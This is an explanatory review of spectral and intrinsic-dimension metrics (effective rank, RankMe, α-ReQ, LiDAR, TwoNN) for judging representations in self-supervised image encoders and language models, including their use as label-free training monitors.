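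Layer width affects effective rank more than it affects the participation ratio. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained language models of nominally 70, 130 and 250 million parameters from scratch, varying the width of the feed-forward layers from one to eight times that of the token vectors. Effective rank grew almost in proportion to width, with fitted exponents of 0.87, 1.07 and 0.87. The exponents for the participation ratio were only 0.44, 0.60 and 0.41, with much noisier fits, so doubling the width roughly doubles the effective rank but raises the participation ratio by about a third to a half. Jha and Reagen conclude that wider layers mostly add directions with little variance. Comparing effective rank between models of different widths therefore mostly measures width.

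### Why researchers expected rank to matter

Interest in these counts grew out of a problem in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabeled data. Joint-embedding methods show the network two altered versions of an image, such as different crops, and train it to give both nearly the same vector. A network could do this perfectly by giving every image the same vector, which is called complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, the vectors still differ but vary along only a few of the available directions. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR guard against collapse by pushing the vectors of different images apart. VICReg does so by adding terms to the training loss that keep each coordinate's variance from falling too low and keep the coordinates uncorrelated.

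The training loss is a poor guide to which runs have succeeded, and these methods do not produce reconstructed images that researchers could inspect. Developers had been choosing their settings by accuracy on labelled data, which partly defeats the purpose of learning without labels. A collapsed spectrum, however, is easy to detect.

Garrido and colleagues use Cover's theorem to link rank to accuracy, but they add that in classification, the highest attainable training accuracy stops improving once the rank exceeds the number of classes. For a task with two classes, this argument is therefore no reason to prefer a representation of rank 500 to one of rank 50.

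The theorem also concerns only the data that the probe trains on, and RankMe is computed from the output of a different part of the network than the one people use. An encoder produces the representations, and a small network called the projector turns them into embeddings, on which the loss operates. Developers discard the projector after training. RankMe measures the embeddings, but in practice people care about the accuracy of a probe on the encoder's output. Garrido and colleagues therefore checked that probe accuracy on training images correlates with accuracy on test images, that accuracy on embeddings correlates with accuracy on representations, and that rank on one dataset correlates with rank on another. The correlations above 0.99 in their paper come from this last check, so they are not evidence of how well rank predicts accuracy.

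### The RankMe experiments

The evidence on accuracy comes from Garrido and colleagues, who trained image encoders with a standard convolutional design, ResNet-50, for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The training methods were SimCLR, VICReg, two variants of VICReg, and DINO, in which a student network imitates a slowly changing teacher. Within each method, they varied learning rate, weight decay and settings that directly affect rank, such as loss weights and softmax temperature. They then tested the encoders on ImageNet and ten other datasets, including satellite images, scenes and car models.

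Among encoders trained with the same method, higher RankMe generally went with higher accuracy, most clearly for DINO. All the encoders did about equally well on the satellite images, so no relationship could show up there. On the car-model images, the most accurate VICReg encoder did not have the highest RankMe. Replacing the linear probe with a small nonlinear network or a nearest-neighbour classifier made little difference.

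The sharper test of RankMe was using it to choose hyperparameters without labels. For probes on the embeddings, selecting VICReg's learning rate by RankMe gave 59.7% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as selecting it with labels. Selecting SimCLR's temperature by RankMe gave 56.5%, against 56.9% with labels, and selecting DINO's teacher temperature gave 53.3%, against 54.6%. Averaged over the other datasets, selecting by RankMe gave higher accuracy than selecting with ImageNet labels for SimCLR's temperature (56.4% against 54.7%), but lower accuracy for DINO's teacher temperature (52.6% against 55.6%).

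This is good evidence that RankMe can replace labels for tuning a known method on photographs. But the experiments varied settings that raise and lower rank, so the sample probably includes collapsed runs, which any measure of rank should catch. The procedure also required judgement when Garrido and colleagues trained on iNaturalist, a dataset of more than 8,000 plant and animal classes. The embeddings had 8,192 coordinates but the encoder's output had only 2,048, and they set a threshold instead of simply picking the highest score. They mention degenerate solutions at full rank in the ImageNet results as well.

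### An exponent near one

A year before the final version of RankMe, Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022) proposed a score in *α-ReQ* whose best value is intermediate. They observed that the eigenvalues of many networks roughly follow a power law, λⱼ ∝ j^(−α), so a plot of log λⱼ against log j is nearly a straight line with slope −α. A large α means variance is concentrated in a few directions. The long spectrum in the table above has α = 1.

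They claim that representations work best when α is close to 1. The idea came partly from neuroscience, where recordings from the visual cortex of mice and macaques show a similar decay. They also prove two results for linear regression on features with a power-law spectrum. The time that gradient descent needs to fit N training examples grows as N^α, and an upper bound on the error on new data rises as α falls. These results favour an α that is neither large nor small, but they don't show that 1 is the best value. The value of 1 comes from earlier work on regression in infinitely many dimensions, where a model can fit noisy data perfectly and still generalise well only if α is 1.

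Agrawal and colleagues then examined layers of nine networks pretrained on ImageNet, drawn from three architecture families. On STL10, another set of object photographs, probe accuracy had a correlation of magnitude 0.92 with α, both among layers with α above 1 and among those with α below 1. But α approached 1 in the deepest layers, and accuracy also rose with depth, as one would expect of networks trained to recognise objects. Depth could therefore also explain the correlation, and its effect is hard to separate from that of α by comparing layers.

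Garrido and colleagues compared α-ReQ with RankMe. α-ReQ sometimes did slightly better on datasets other than ImageNet, but its failures were larger than RankMe's. When it was used to choose VICReg's learning rate, ImageNet accuracy was 36.2%, against 59.7% with RankMe. They attribute the problem to the power-law assumption, which fails for embeddings. For example, a straight-line fit to the eigenvalues 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 gives an α of about 3.4, although one large eigenvalue followed by three equal ones is not a power law.

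### LiDAR and the question of which variance counts

In *LiDAR*, Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2024) object to any score that uses the covariance spectrum alone. Whitening can inflate such a score, and random embeddings can also have a high rank. Some training losses include a term that directly rewards high rank, so a good score may reflect that term rather than anything the network has learned about images. They found that the rank of I-JEPA, which predicts hidden parts of an image, rose sharply early in training and then fell quickly, and that accuracy peaked far from the point of maximum rank.

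LiDAR (short for Linear Discriminant Analysis Rank) measures variance relative to the task on which the network trained. It treats each image as a class of its own and generates many altered versions of it. Let Σ_b be the covariance of the class averages, and let Σ_w be the average covariance of the altered versions around their own class average, plus a small constant on the diagonal. LiDAR is the entropy-based count from the eigenvalues of

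Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2).

Suppose that along one coordinate the class averages have variance 4 and the altered versions have variance 1 around those averages, while a second coordinate is pure noise with variance 10. The covariance eigenvalues are 5 and 10, so the effective rank is 1.89. LiDAR's eigenvalues are 4 and 0, so LiDAR is 1. Thilak and colleagues prove more generally that adding independent noise coordinates can raise LiDAR only by a small amount due to the constant.

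The whitening argument also mostly does not apply to LiDAR. An invertible linear map M turns Σ_b into MΣ_bMᵀ and, if the constant is negligible, Σ_w into MΣ_wMᵀ, so the eigenvalues of Σ_w⁻¹Σ_b, from which LiDAR is computed, do not change. But using the score means assuming that whatever the alterations change is irrelevant. If they include shifts in colour, LiDAR will discount directions that encode colour, which are needed for a task such as sorting flowers by colour.

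Thilak and colleagues compared the scores with the accuracy of linear probes on ImageNet. They also tested RankMe on altered images instead of clean ones. The table gives Spearman correlations. Those for I-JEPA and data2vec, another method that predicts hidden content, are for the student network.

| Method and search | RankMe | RankMe on altered images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, one setting varied at a time | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
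| I-JEPA, 20 random combinations of settings | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| data2vec, one setting varied at a time | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| VICReg, 32 combinations, after 100 epochs | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.92 |

LiDAR correlates with accuracy much more strongly than RankMe does for data2vec and VICReg. For I-JEPA, computing RankMe on altered images removes most of the difference, and in the random search this gives the highest correlation of any metric. The I-JEPA and data2vec comparisons pool checkpoints from the same runs, so part of the correlation may reflect accuracy and rank changing together during training.

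A high correlation also did not guarantee a good choice. In the random search, RankMe had a correlation of 0.95, yet the model with the highest RankMe had a probe accuracy of 53.4%, compared with 69.0% for the best available model. Choosing by LiDAR gave a model with 61.2% when LiDAR was computed on the student network and 66.9% when it was computed on the teacher. A correlation summarizes the whole list of models, but a developer uses only the top one, so a single bad model with an inflated score can lead to a poor choice.

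The VICReg comparison is somewhat unfair to RankMe, because Thilak and colleagues computed both scores on the encoder's output, whereas Garrido and colleagues designed RankMe for the projector's output. LiDAR, conversely, sometimes correlated negatively with accuracy on VICReg's high-dimensional embeddings. Its values also depend on how each method alters images, so they are hard to compare between methods.

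### Sewers and speech

Most of this evidence concerns photographs of everyday objects and scenes. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in the Wild* (Otero, Mateus and Balestriero, 2024) instead tested RankMe on detecting defects in sewer inspection images. Balestriero is also an author of RankMe. In about 250 experiments, the team trained small encoders with five self-supervised methods, with defects making up as little as 1% of the training images. They found no correlation between RankMe and performance, even though performance varied widely. On a balanced validation set, F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed defects and false alarms, ranged from 0.03 to 0.81 among the SimCLR, BYOL and DINO encoders. Otero and colleagues conclude that choosing settings without labels is currently impossible on this task.

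The result fits the theory behind RankMe better than it may seem to. The task had two classes, images with a defect and images without, and for two classes the argument from Cover's theorem applies only up to about two dimensions. A defect may also occupy a small part of the image and contribute little to the variance. Two-class tasks and low-variance signals are both common in safety monitoring, where a probe typically looks for one rare property.

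Results for speech models are more mixed. Aldeneh, Thilak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank*, found that within a given layer, rank correlated with performance on several tasks, including on recordings unlike the training data. But layers with lower rank sometimes did better than layers with higher rank, so rank was not a reliable way to choose which layer to probe for a task. They recommend using rank to monitor training.

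Researchers disagree about whether a better score must measure more than the spectrum. Shestov (2025), in *Topological Metric for Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation*, reports that a measure of the data's shape at several scales predicts performance better than existing unsupervised metrics. Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude from a wide comparison of metrics that linear deficiencies in the embeddings explain most failures to generalise, and that more complex measures add little to this explanation. If they are right, the spectrum is well suited to detecting failures, though it is still a poor guide to which model is best.

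### What the measures detect reliably

Spectral counts are most dependable for detecting collapse within one training method, at one layer and on one set of inputs. When Thilak and colleagues varied the size of the masked blocks in I-JEPA, RankMe tracked accuracy poorly for most of the models but did identify the worst one. This is roughly what one would expect if a high RankMe score is necessary but not sufficient for good performance. That relationship also explains why RankMe looks better in studies that include failed runs than in studies where every run trained reasonably well.

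The measures also differ as warnings of collapse. An effective rank of 1.18 doesn't show that the weak directions have gone, since in the short example all four are still there and a probe may depend on any of them. RankMe gives the weak directions more weight, so it is the better choice for detecting their loss. Stable rank and the participation ratio mostly measure how much the strongest direction dominates. That direction may reflect only a shared offset or, in language models, a few very large activations, so it helps to centre the data and inspect the largest eigenvalue before treating a low value as collapse.

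## Effective rank in language models

In a language model, one direction can hold nearly all the variance of a layer even when nothing is wrong. A few tokens have vectors far longer than the rest because one or two of their coordinates take enormous values, called massive activations. Variance depends on squared length, so these few tokens can dominate the spectrum. If one token in every 256 has a vector 200 times as long as the others and always points the same way, it contributes 40,000 units of squared length for every 255 from the other tokens, and its direction holds about 99.4% of the variance.

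Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, measured the effect in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model with 28 layers and 1,024 entries per vector. At layer 14 of the unmodified model, one direction held 99.5% of the variance and the effective rank was 1.06. With that share fixed, the effective rank could only range from 1.03, if one other direction held the remaining 0.5%, to 1.07, if all 1,023 shared it equally. This range is too narrow for effective rank to reveal a collapse.

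The usual remedy is to divide each token's vector by the root mean square of its entries. This gives all the vectors the same length, so a token with a massive activation counts no more than any other.

| Layer and treatment | Variance in first direction | Effective rank | RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 14, raw | 99.5% | 1.06 | 120 |
| Layer 14, normalised per token | 5.8% | 309 | 718 |
| Last layer, raw | 13.4% | 193 | 771 |
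| Last layer, normalised per token | 13.1% | 192 | 765 |

RankMe gives weak directions more weight, so it keeps a usable range on raw activations, but normalisation still multiplies it by six at layer 14. The last layer barely changes because the model has already applied a similar normalisation there. As a result, the last layer has by far the higher effective rank on raw activations, but layer 14 does on normalised ones. Normalising discards the lengths of the vectors and any information those lengths carry, so neither version is simply correct. An effective rank for a middle layer means very little unless the researchers say which version they computed.

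### Choosing a layer

The best evidence that spectral statistics are useful in language models concerns the choice of layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the vectors from every layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as classifying, clustering and reranking texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network.

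They also computed seven label-free metrics at each layer of Pythia-410M, an open model. One was spectral entropy, whose exponential is an uncentred effective rank. All seven were strongly related to the average task score, so a developer without labelled data might use them to narrow down the choice of layer. The score was most strongly related to metrics other than spectral entropy, including two that test whether a prompt's representation stays similar after typing errors are added. In BERT, which reads text in both directions, different metrics had the strongest relationships.

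Skean and colleagues mainly report distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and so doesn't show the direction of a relationship. Their signed correlations for Pythia-410M are mostly negative, meaning that layers with higher entropy tended to do worse. Someone who picked the layer with the highest rank, as one would pick an image encoder by RankMe, would therefore tend to pick a poor one. The evidence also comes from the layers of single models, and neighbouring layers have similar representations, so there are fewer independent observations than layers.

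The meaning of the low entropy in the middle layers is less clear. Skean and colleagues attribute it to the network filtering out noise, and point out that an image model trained to predict the next patch has the same dip, while other image models do not. Massive activations could also produce a dip. In Qwen3-0.6B, the middle layer no longer looked compressed after Wang normalised the tokens.

(One of the theorems in *Layer by Layer* has its inequality the wrong way round. It puts the count from singular values at or below the count from eigenvalues, when in fact it is never the lower of the two. The experiments do not depend on the theorem.)

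### Checkpoints during pretraining

A relationship that holds across layers may not hold over the course of training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracks the OLMo-2 and Pythia models using snapshots that their developers released from throughout training. Li and colleagues ran 15,000 web texts through each snapshot and took the last token's vector at the last layer. They call their statistic RankMe, but they normalise the covariance eigenvalues, which gives the effective rank.

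The loss fell almost steadily, while the effective rank dropped as the learning rate ramped up at the start, then rose two- to threefold, and then fell again. Li and colleagues found this sequence in both families, at sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They also reproduced it in a small linear model trained to predict classes, provided that some classes were much more common than others and that the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were classes. When they removed either condition, the final fall in effective rank disappeared. Language models meet both conditions, because some words are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the width of a layer.

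The models developed different abilities in different phases. During the expansion, their predictions came to resemble the frequencies of short phrases in the training data, most closely near the end of that phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose mostly during the contraction that followed. A developer who treated rising effective rank as a sign of progress, and stopped training when it began to fall, would have missed most of that gain. On SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank in all six models tested, with coefficients between −0.62 and −0.89.

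The correlations are less reliable than the phases. Snapshots of one run are not independent, and any two quantities that drift during training will correlate. Wang treats a whole run as a single observation for this reason, while Li and colleagues report p-values as low as 10⁻⁹ from snapshots. SciQ accuracy also improved during both the expansion and contraction phases, so the sign of its correlation with rank depends partly on how many snapshots come from each phase.

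In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed the ten directions of greatest variance from Pythia-1B's representations, and SciQ accuracy went from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 22.5%, about the level of guessing among four options. Larger models gave similar results. Li and colleagues conclude that one should use measures of the full spectrum. That is reasonable, but the result also counts against weighting directions by their variance, as effective rank does, because accuracy depended least on the directions with the most variance.

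### Rank after fine-tuning and under damage

Li and colleagues tracked effective rank through three stages of training after pretraining in Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1. Effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate written answers, and during direct preference optimisation, which trains it to favour the better of two answers. It fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's answers are correct. This last stage made the model more likely to solve a competition maths problem within 16 attempts but less likely to solve it within 256, so the fall in rank accompanied a narrower range of solutions.

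Li and colleagues suspect that the expansion of effective rank during supervised fine-tuning makes models less robust to inputs unlike the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned pretraining snapshots of OLMo-2-1B on one set of conversations and measured the loss on another. Later snapshots reached a lower loss on the first set, but on the second the loss levelled off or got slightly worse. But the experiment varied the length of pretraining, not the rank, and later snapshots differ from earlier ones in many ways. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

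Wang deliberately damaged a model. Each run fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B for 1,000 steps on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions with answers, and each condition had three random seeds. Wang measured the loss and the spectrum on 256 held-out texts, using normalised tokens from the last layer.

In one condition, the model saw only eight examples, about 500 times each. Its final held-out loss was 4.43, compared with 2.53 in a healthy run, so the geometric mean probability it gave to the correct next token was about 1.2% instead of 8%. But its effective rank was 329, against 175 in the healthy run, and its centred RankMe was 878 against 813. By the usual reading of these metrics, the worst model had the richest representations, and this happened with all three seeds. Variance had moved from the leading direction, whose share fell from 13% to 9%, to the weaker ones. Wang observed this redistribution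 but does not explain it.

A learning rate 15 times too high also harmed the model, raising the loss to 3.15, but the centred RankMe fell. The effective rank rose slightly, to 183, but this change was within the noise between seeds. In a second set of runs with the same fault, the centred RankMe fell for all three seeds, while the uncentred RankMe rose for two of them, so subtracting the mean reversed the direction of change for those two. This is probably because the damaged models' token vectors pointed in less similar directions, which shortened their mean. Without centring, a shorter mean can raise RankMe even while the rest of the spectrum narrows.

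The evidence for the inversion comes from one rather extreme kind of damage in one small model, but it still refutes the rule that a rising rank is a good sign. An alarm set for falling rank would miss the duplicated data at any threshold.

### The rank of weights in 108 models

Weight matrices also have a spectrum, which can be computed without any inputs. Much of the earlier argument that low rank harms language models concerned the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token and is multiplied by the model's final vector to score each possible next token. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested that argument in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* by training 108 OLMo-style models from scratch, with 18 combinations of settings at each of six sizes from 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters. They computed the effective rank of the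 unembedding matrix from its normalised singular values, as RankMe does for activations, and expressed it as a percentage of the largest possible value, called "weight rank" below.

Across all 108 models, those with higher weight rank tended to have lower loss on text like the training data (Spearman correlation −0.70). But weight rank could vary widely among models with nearly the same loss. It ranged from about 40% to 80% among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5.

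Much of the variation came from training settings. Larger batches raised weight rank, perhaps because in small batches the most common tokens dominate the updates and push many rows of the matrix in similar directions. The loss, however, was lowest at intermediate batch sizes. Stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, also raised weight rank, although the two smallest sizes did best with weak decay. Ending training with the learning rate at 10% of its peak, instead of near zero, kept weight rank higher but made the loss worse.

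Training on more text improved both weight rank and loss, which helps explain the overall correlation. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the additional text, because Kulkarni and colleagues also increased the batch size to keep the number of steps manageable.

Controlling for all the training settings shrank the correlation to −0.13 in one analysis and −0.26 in another. These controls could hide a real effect if some settings improve a model by raising its weight rank, but weight rank also added nothing to cross-validated predictions based on model size, compute and amount of text alone. However, the correlation was still −0.72 after adjusting for model size and amount of text with a fitted scaling law. Within single model sizes, and with the settings controlled, the correlation was significant only among the largest models (−0.48, from just 18 models).

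In the same models, higher activation rank went with higher loss, with a correlation of 0.77 for the last token's vector at the final layer. Controlling for the settings reduced this correlation to −0.12. Weight-matrix rank had the opposite relationship with loss before the controls and also almost none after them, so evidence about the rank of a weight matrix cannot support a claim about representations.

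#### Late degradation, quantization and fine-tuning

Small Pythia models get worse towards the end of pretraining, which earlier researchers blamed on the low rank of the unembedding matrix. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M, except that its attention and feed-forward parts ran in sequence instead of in parallel. Pythia-14M's weight rank dropped sharply late in training as its loss got worse, but neither happened in the new model. A second version, trained on less text with a batch size of 32, lost much of its weight rank, though more gradually than Pythia-14M, and did not degrade.

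Low weight rank is therefore not sufficient for late degradation. Kulkarni and colleagues also say it isn't necessary, but these runs don't show that, because the only model that degraded had also lost rank. A sudden drop in weight rank might still be a warning sign, unlike a slow decline.

Weight rank did best at predicting loss after quantization. In the 4-million-parameter models, this loss rose almost steadily as weight rank fell. Some models trained with weak weight decay performed well at full precision despite extremely low weight rank, but deteriorated badly when quantized. The pattern was looser at 28 million parameters and inconsistent at 75 million. The paper's appendix describes the least affected models as tending to have lower weight rank, which is hard to reconcile with the main text. Weak weight decay is also a plausible common cause of low weight rank and higher loss after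 quantization, because it lets some weights grow large, and large weights make rounding coarser for all the others.

Neither weight rank nor pretraining loss reliably predicted the final loss after fine-tuning on Python code or mathematical web pages. Weight rank was also largely unrelated to how much of their original ability the models kept, and the models that had collapsed most under weak weight decay tended to do best on the original text after fine-tuning. The rank of activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the loss on code, but a linear adjustment for model size and amount of text reduced this to −0.14.

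### Comparing models from different developers

Developers often compare models that differ in much more than a few training settings. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) computed the effective rank of last-layer activations, as a fraction of its maximum, for eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Models with a higher effective rank tended to score lower on all three benchmarks, but with only eight models, none of these correlations was statistically significant. Larger models also tended to have a lower effective rank, so size could account for much of the pattern.

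Chakraborty and colleagues measured effective rank on prompts of several lengths and ranked the models by their highest values. Using the mean or median gave similar rankings, but using the lowest value reversed the order.

For activations, higher rank has tended to go with worse performance across the layers of Pythia-410M, across snapshots of a training run and across models, the opposite of what Garrido and colleagues found for image encoders. But in each of these language-model comparisons, depth, training time or model size varied along with rank, and all three usually stay nearly constant when a developer updates a model. Wang's damaged models are the closest match to that situation, and among them the direction of the relationship between rank and performance depended on the kind of damage.

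### Held-out loss as the baseline to beat

Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in effective rank could warn of unsafe behaviour before it appears in a model's outputs. A strong baseline for any such monitor is the model's loss on a fixed set of held-out texts, which takes little compute to measure and needs no labels, since language models learn by predicting the next token. A spectral statistic such as effective rank is useful as a warning only if it provides information that this loss does not.

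Wang tested this by training Qwen3-0.6B normally for 300 steps with each of three seeds and then splitting each run into four branches. One branch stayed healthy, one had an excessive learning rate, one had duplicated data, and one trained on school maths problems at eight times the normal learning rate. The maths branch is the most realistic case because the update improved the model on its intended task but harmed it elsewhere. The loss on maths problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10, while the loss on the original kind of instructions rose from 2.58 to 2.98.

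The monitor recorded five statistics every ten steps, including the effective rank and the centred RankMe. For each statistic, it kept separate running totals of upward and downward departures from the healthy baseline, and it raised an alarm when any total passed a threshold. Wang set the baselines and thresholds on the healthy branches of two seeds, tested them on the third, and repeated this until each seed had been the test seed. The competing alarm went off when the held-out loss exceeded its healthy mean by three standard deviations.

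The spectral monitor detected the damage in all nine damaged branches within 60 steps, but the loss alarm came first in six and at the same time in two. The monitor came first in the remaining branch, by one ten-step interval. It also raised false alarms on all three healthy test branches, while the loss alarm raised none. Healthy runs with different seeds differed by more than the normal fluctuation within a run, so thresholds from two seeds did not carry over to a third. The monitor's one advantage was that the direction of its first alarm helped to separate duplicated data from the other two faults. An alarm triggered only by a fall in centred RankMe never detected the duplicated data.

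This test was demanding for the spectrum and in one respect unfair, because Wang defined damage by the held-out loss on the same texts that the loss alarm used. The alarm was therefore almost certain to detect the damage. A model that had lost its tendency to refuse requests might show little change in that loss, and the experiment didn't test whether a spectral statistic would detect such a change any better. The results also come from a single model with 0.6 billion parameters.

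A fairer comparison uses an outcome that neither measure defines. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary pretraining with five methods that save memory by restricting the rank of weights or updates. The method with the lowest loss at every model size was not always the best on other tasks, which gave them reason to look beyond the loss. Using 90 checkpoints of models with 60 to 350 million parameters, they predicted the average score on 11 language tasks and tested the predictions on a model size or training method left out of the fit.

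| Predictor | Correlation with actual scores, new size | Correlation with actual scores, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | 0.873 | 0.864 |
| Eight geometric features | 0.498 | 0.431 |
| Both | 0.913 | 0.895 |

On their own, the geometric features predicted task scores much less well than the loss did, but adding them to the loss improved the predictions a little. This gain is probably overstated. Shivagunde and colleagues chose the eight features because their correlations with the task scores had the same sign at all three model sizes, so the held-out size had already influenced the choice. They also trained each model only once. Most of the metrics they started from describe weights or the shape of the loss around a checkpoint, so the improvement is little evidence about the effective rank of activations.

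## Intrinsic dimension

A covariance spectrum describes how far representations extend along straight lines, so it cannot show that they lie on a curve. Suppose they lie along a helix. One coordinate, the distance along the helix, is enough to locate any point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. But if the helix has many turns and the same variance in all three directions, its effective rank is almost 3.

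Global intrinsic dimension is a single number for a whole set of representations, while local intrinsic dimension describes the neighbourhood of one point. In a dataset shaped like a sheet of paper with a thread attached, the local dimension is 2 on the sheet and 1 on the thread.

Researchers also use "intrinsic dimension" for a property of weights. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) fine-tuned models by adjusting only d numbers, which a fixed random projection turned into changes to all the weights. They looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. For the language model RoBERTa-Large, about 200 numbers were enough on a paraphrase-recognition task. Finding this d takes many training runs on a labelled task, so it is not a label-free metric. A low d also does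 not imply that the activations have a low dimension.

### Estimating dimension from neighbours

Within a small region of evenly scattered points, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a surface and multiplies it by 2^d in d dimensions. Most estimators infer d from this growth. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d’Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, the estimator that uses the fewest neighbours. It needs only r₁ and r₂, the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

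A ball of radius r in d dimensions has a volume proportional to r^d. Compare the ball that reaches the first neighbour, with volume proportional to r₁^d, and the shell between the first and second neighbours, with volume proportional to r₂^d − r₁^d. If the points fall independently and their density is locally constant, these two volumes are independent draws from the same exponential distribution. The probability that one such draw is more than x times the other is 1/(1 + x). Write μ for r₂/r₁. The shell is then μ^d − 1 times as large as the ball, so

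P(μ > m) = 1/(1 + m^d − 1) = m^(−d).

The density cancels out of this distribution, in which log μ has a mean of 1/d. The maximum-likelihood estimate of d is the number of points divided by the sum of their log μ. For example, the ratios 1.05, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 3.2 have logarithms that sum to 2.32, so the estimate is 5/2.32, or 2.16. If the last ratio were 10 instead of 3.2, the estimate would fall to 1.45.

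Facco and colleagues fit a line to the distribution of μ instead of averaging logarithms, and they discard the 10% of points with the largest ratios because outliers distort the fit. For 2,500 points drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, the estimate was 6.05 with all the points and 22.16 without the discarded ones.

Levina and Bickel had earlier proposed a method that uses more neighbours, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (2004). If T_j is the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbour, the local estimate is

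[ (1/(k − 1)) Σ log(T_k/T_j) ]^(−1),

with the sum running over the k − 1 nearest neighbours. Averaging over all the points gives a global estimate. The standard deviation of a single local estimate is roughly the true dimension divided by √(k − 3). With 20 neighbours and a true dimension of 12, that is about 2.9, so one input's score is very noisy unless k is large. But a large k brings in distant points, for which the density may no longer be constant.

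The minimum-spanning-tree estimator takes a more global approach, using the tree that connects all n points with the smallest total edge length. Typical gaps between neighbours shrink as n^(−1/d), and the tree has n − 1 edges, so its length grows as n^((d−1)/d). One computes the length for random samples of increasing size and plots its logarithm against log n. The slope s then gives d = 1/(1 − s). If quadrupling the number of points doubles the length, s is 1/2 and d is 2. Small errors in s matter a lot at high dimensions, because a slope of 0.95 gives 20 dimensions and a slope of 0.96 gives 25.

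### Where the estimates fail

TwoNN fails on evenly spaced points. In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix. Nearly every point then has a neighbour on each side at almost the same distance, so μ is close to 1, log μ is close to 0 and the estimate diverges to infinity. The Levina–Bickel estimate is also wrong, but by less. On a straight line with equal spacing, 20 neighbours lie at distances of 1, 1, 2, 2 and so on up to 10, 10, and the formula gives 1.2 instead of 1. The minimum-spanning-tree estimate converges to 1, because adding points to a curve barely lengthens the tree. Mordacq and colleagues consider the example relevant because self-supervised training makes representations depend on one another, which violates the assumption of independent points. Near-duplicate inputs lower the TwoNN estimate, because they make r₁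 tiny and μ very large.

Levina and Bickel found that estimates come out too low in high dimensions, a problem they describe as common to all dimension estimators. Halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour takes four times as many points in two dimensions but about a million times as many in twenty. In high dimensions, even the nearest neighbours are therefore far enough away that the surface may have curved and the density changed.

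Noise makes the estimated dimension depend on scale. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With samples of about 1,000 points, TwoNN gave the expected estimate of 2. In larger samples, neighbours were closer together, so the noise was larger relative to the distances between them and the estimate rose. The usual remedy is to compute the dimension at several sample or neighbourhood sizes and look for a range over which it stays constant.

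Unequal stretching also changes the estimate. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that an invertible linear map leaves the true dimension of a surface unchanged, but a finite sample will look like a line if the map multiplies one coordinate by a large enough factor. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019), Ansuini, Laio and colleagues produced this effect in images of handwritten digits by adding a random amount of brightness to each whole image. The estimated dimension of the images fell from about 13 to 3, but a network trained on them still classified about 98% correctly.

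A few tokens with massive activations should distort nearest-neighbour estimates of intrinsic dimension less than a covariance spectrum. In TwoNN, each point contributes one ratio of neighbour distances, however long its vector is.

### The origin of "lower is better"

Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets. They used about 2,000 training images to estimate the intrinsic dimension of each network's last hidden layer. It ranged from about 12 for the deepest ResNet to about 25 for AlexNet, and networks with a lower dimension were more accurate on test images. The correlation between dimension and top-5 score, which counts an image as correctly classified if its label is among the network's five best guesses, had a magnitude of 0.94.

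They also showed that the covariance spectrum could not explain this result. In VGG-16, the last hidden layer had an intrinsic dimension of about 18, but capturing 90% of its variance took about 200 principal components. Gaussian data generated with the same covariance, and therefore the same effective rank, had an estimated intrinsic dimension about a hundred times higher. The number of principal components also changed across layers in a similar way in trained and untrained networks, while the profile of intrinsic dimension differed between them.

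A small network trained on digits with shuffled labels fitted its training data perfectly, but the dimension grew in its later layers instead of falling. Ma and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern during training, as summarised in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026). When some labels were wrong, the last layer's dimension fell and then rose as the network overfitted, while test accuracy rose and then fell. However, a rising dimension is not a fully dependable sign of overfitting. In a pilot experiment by Ansuini and colleagues, the dimension rose slowly after its initial fall without much overfitting.

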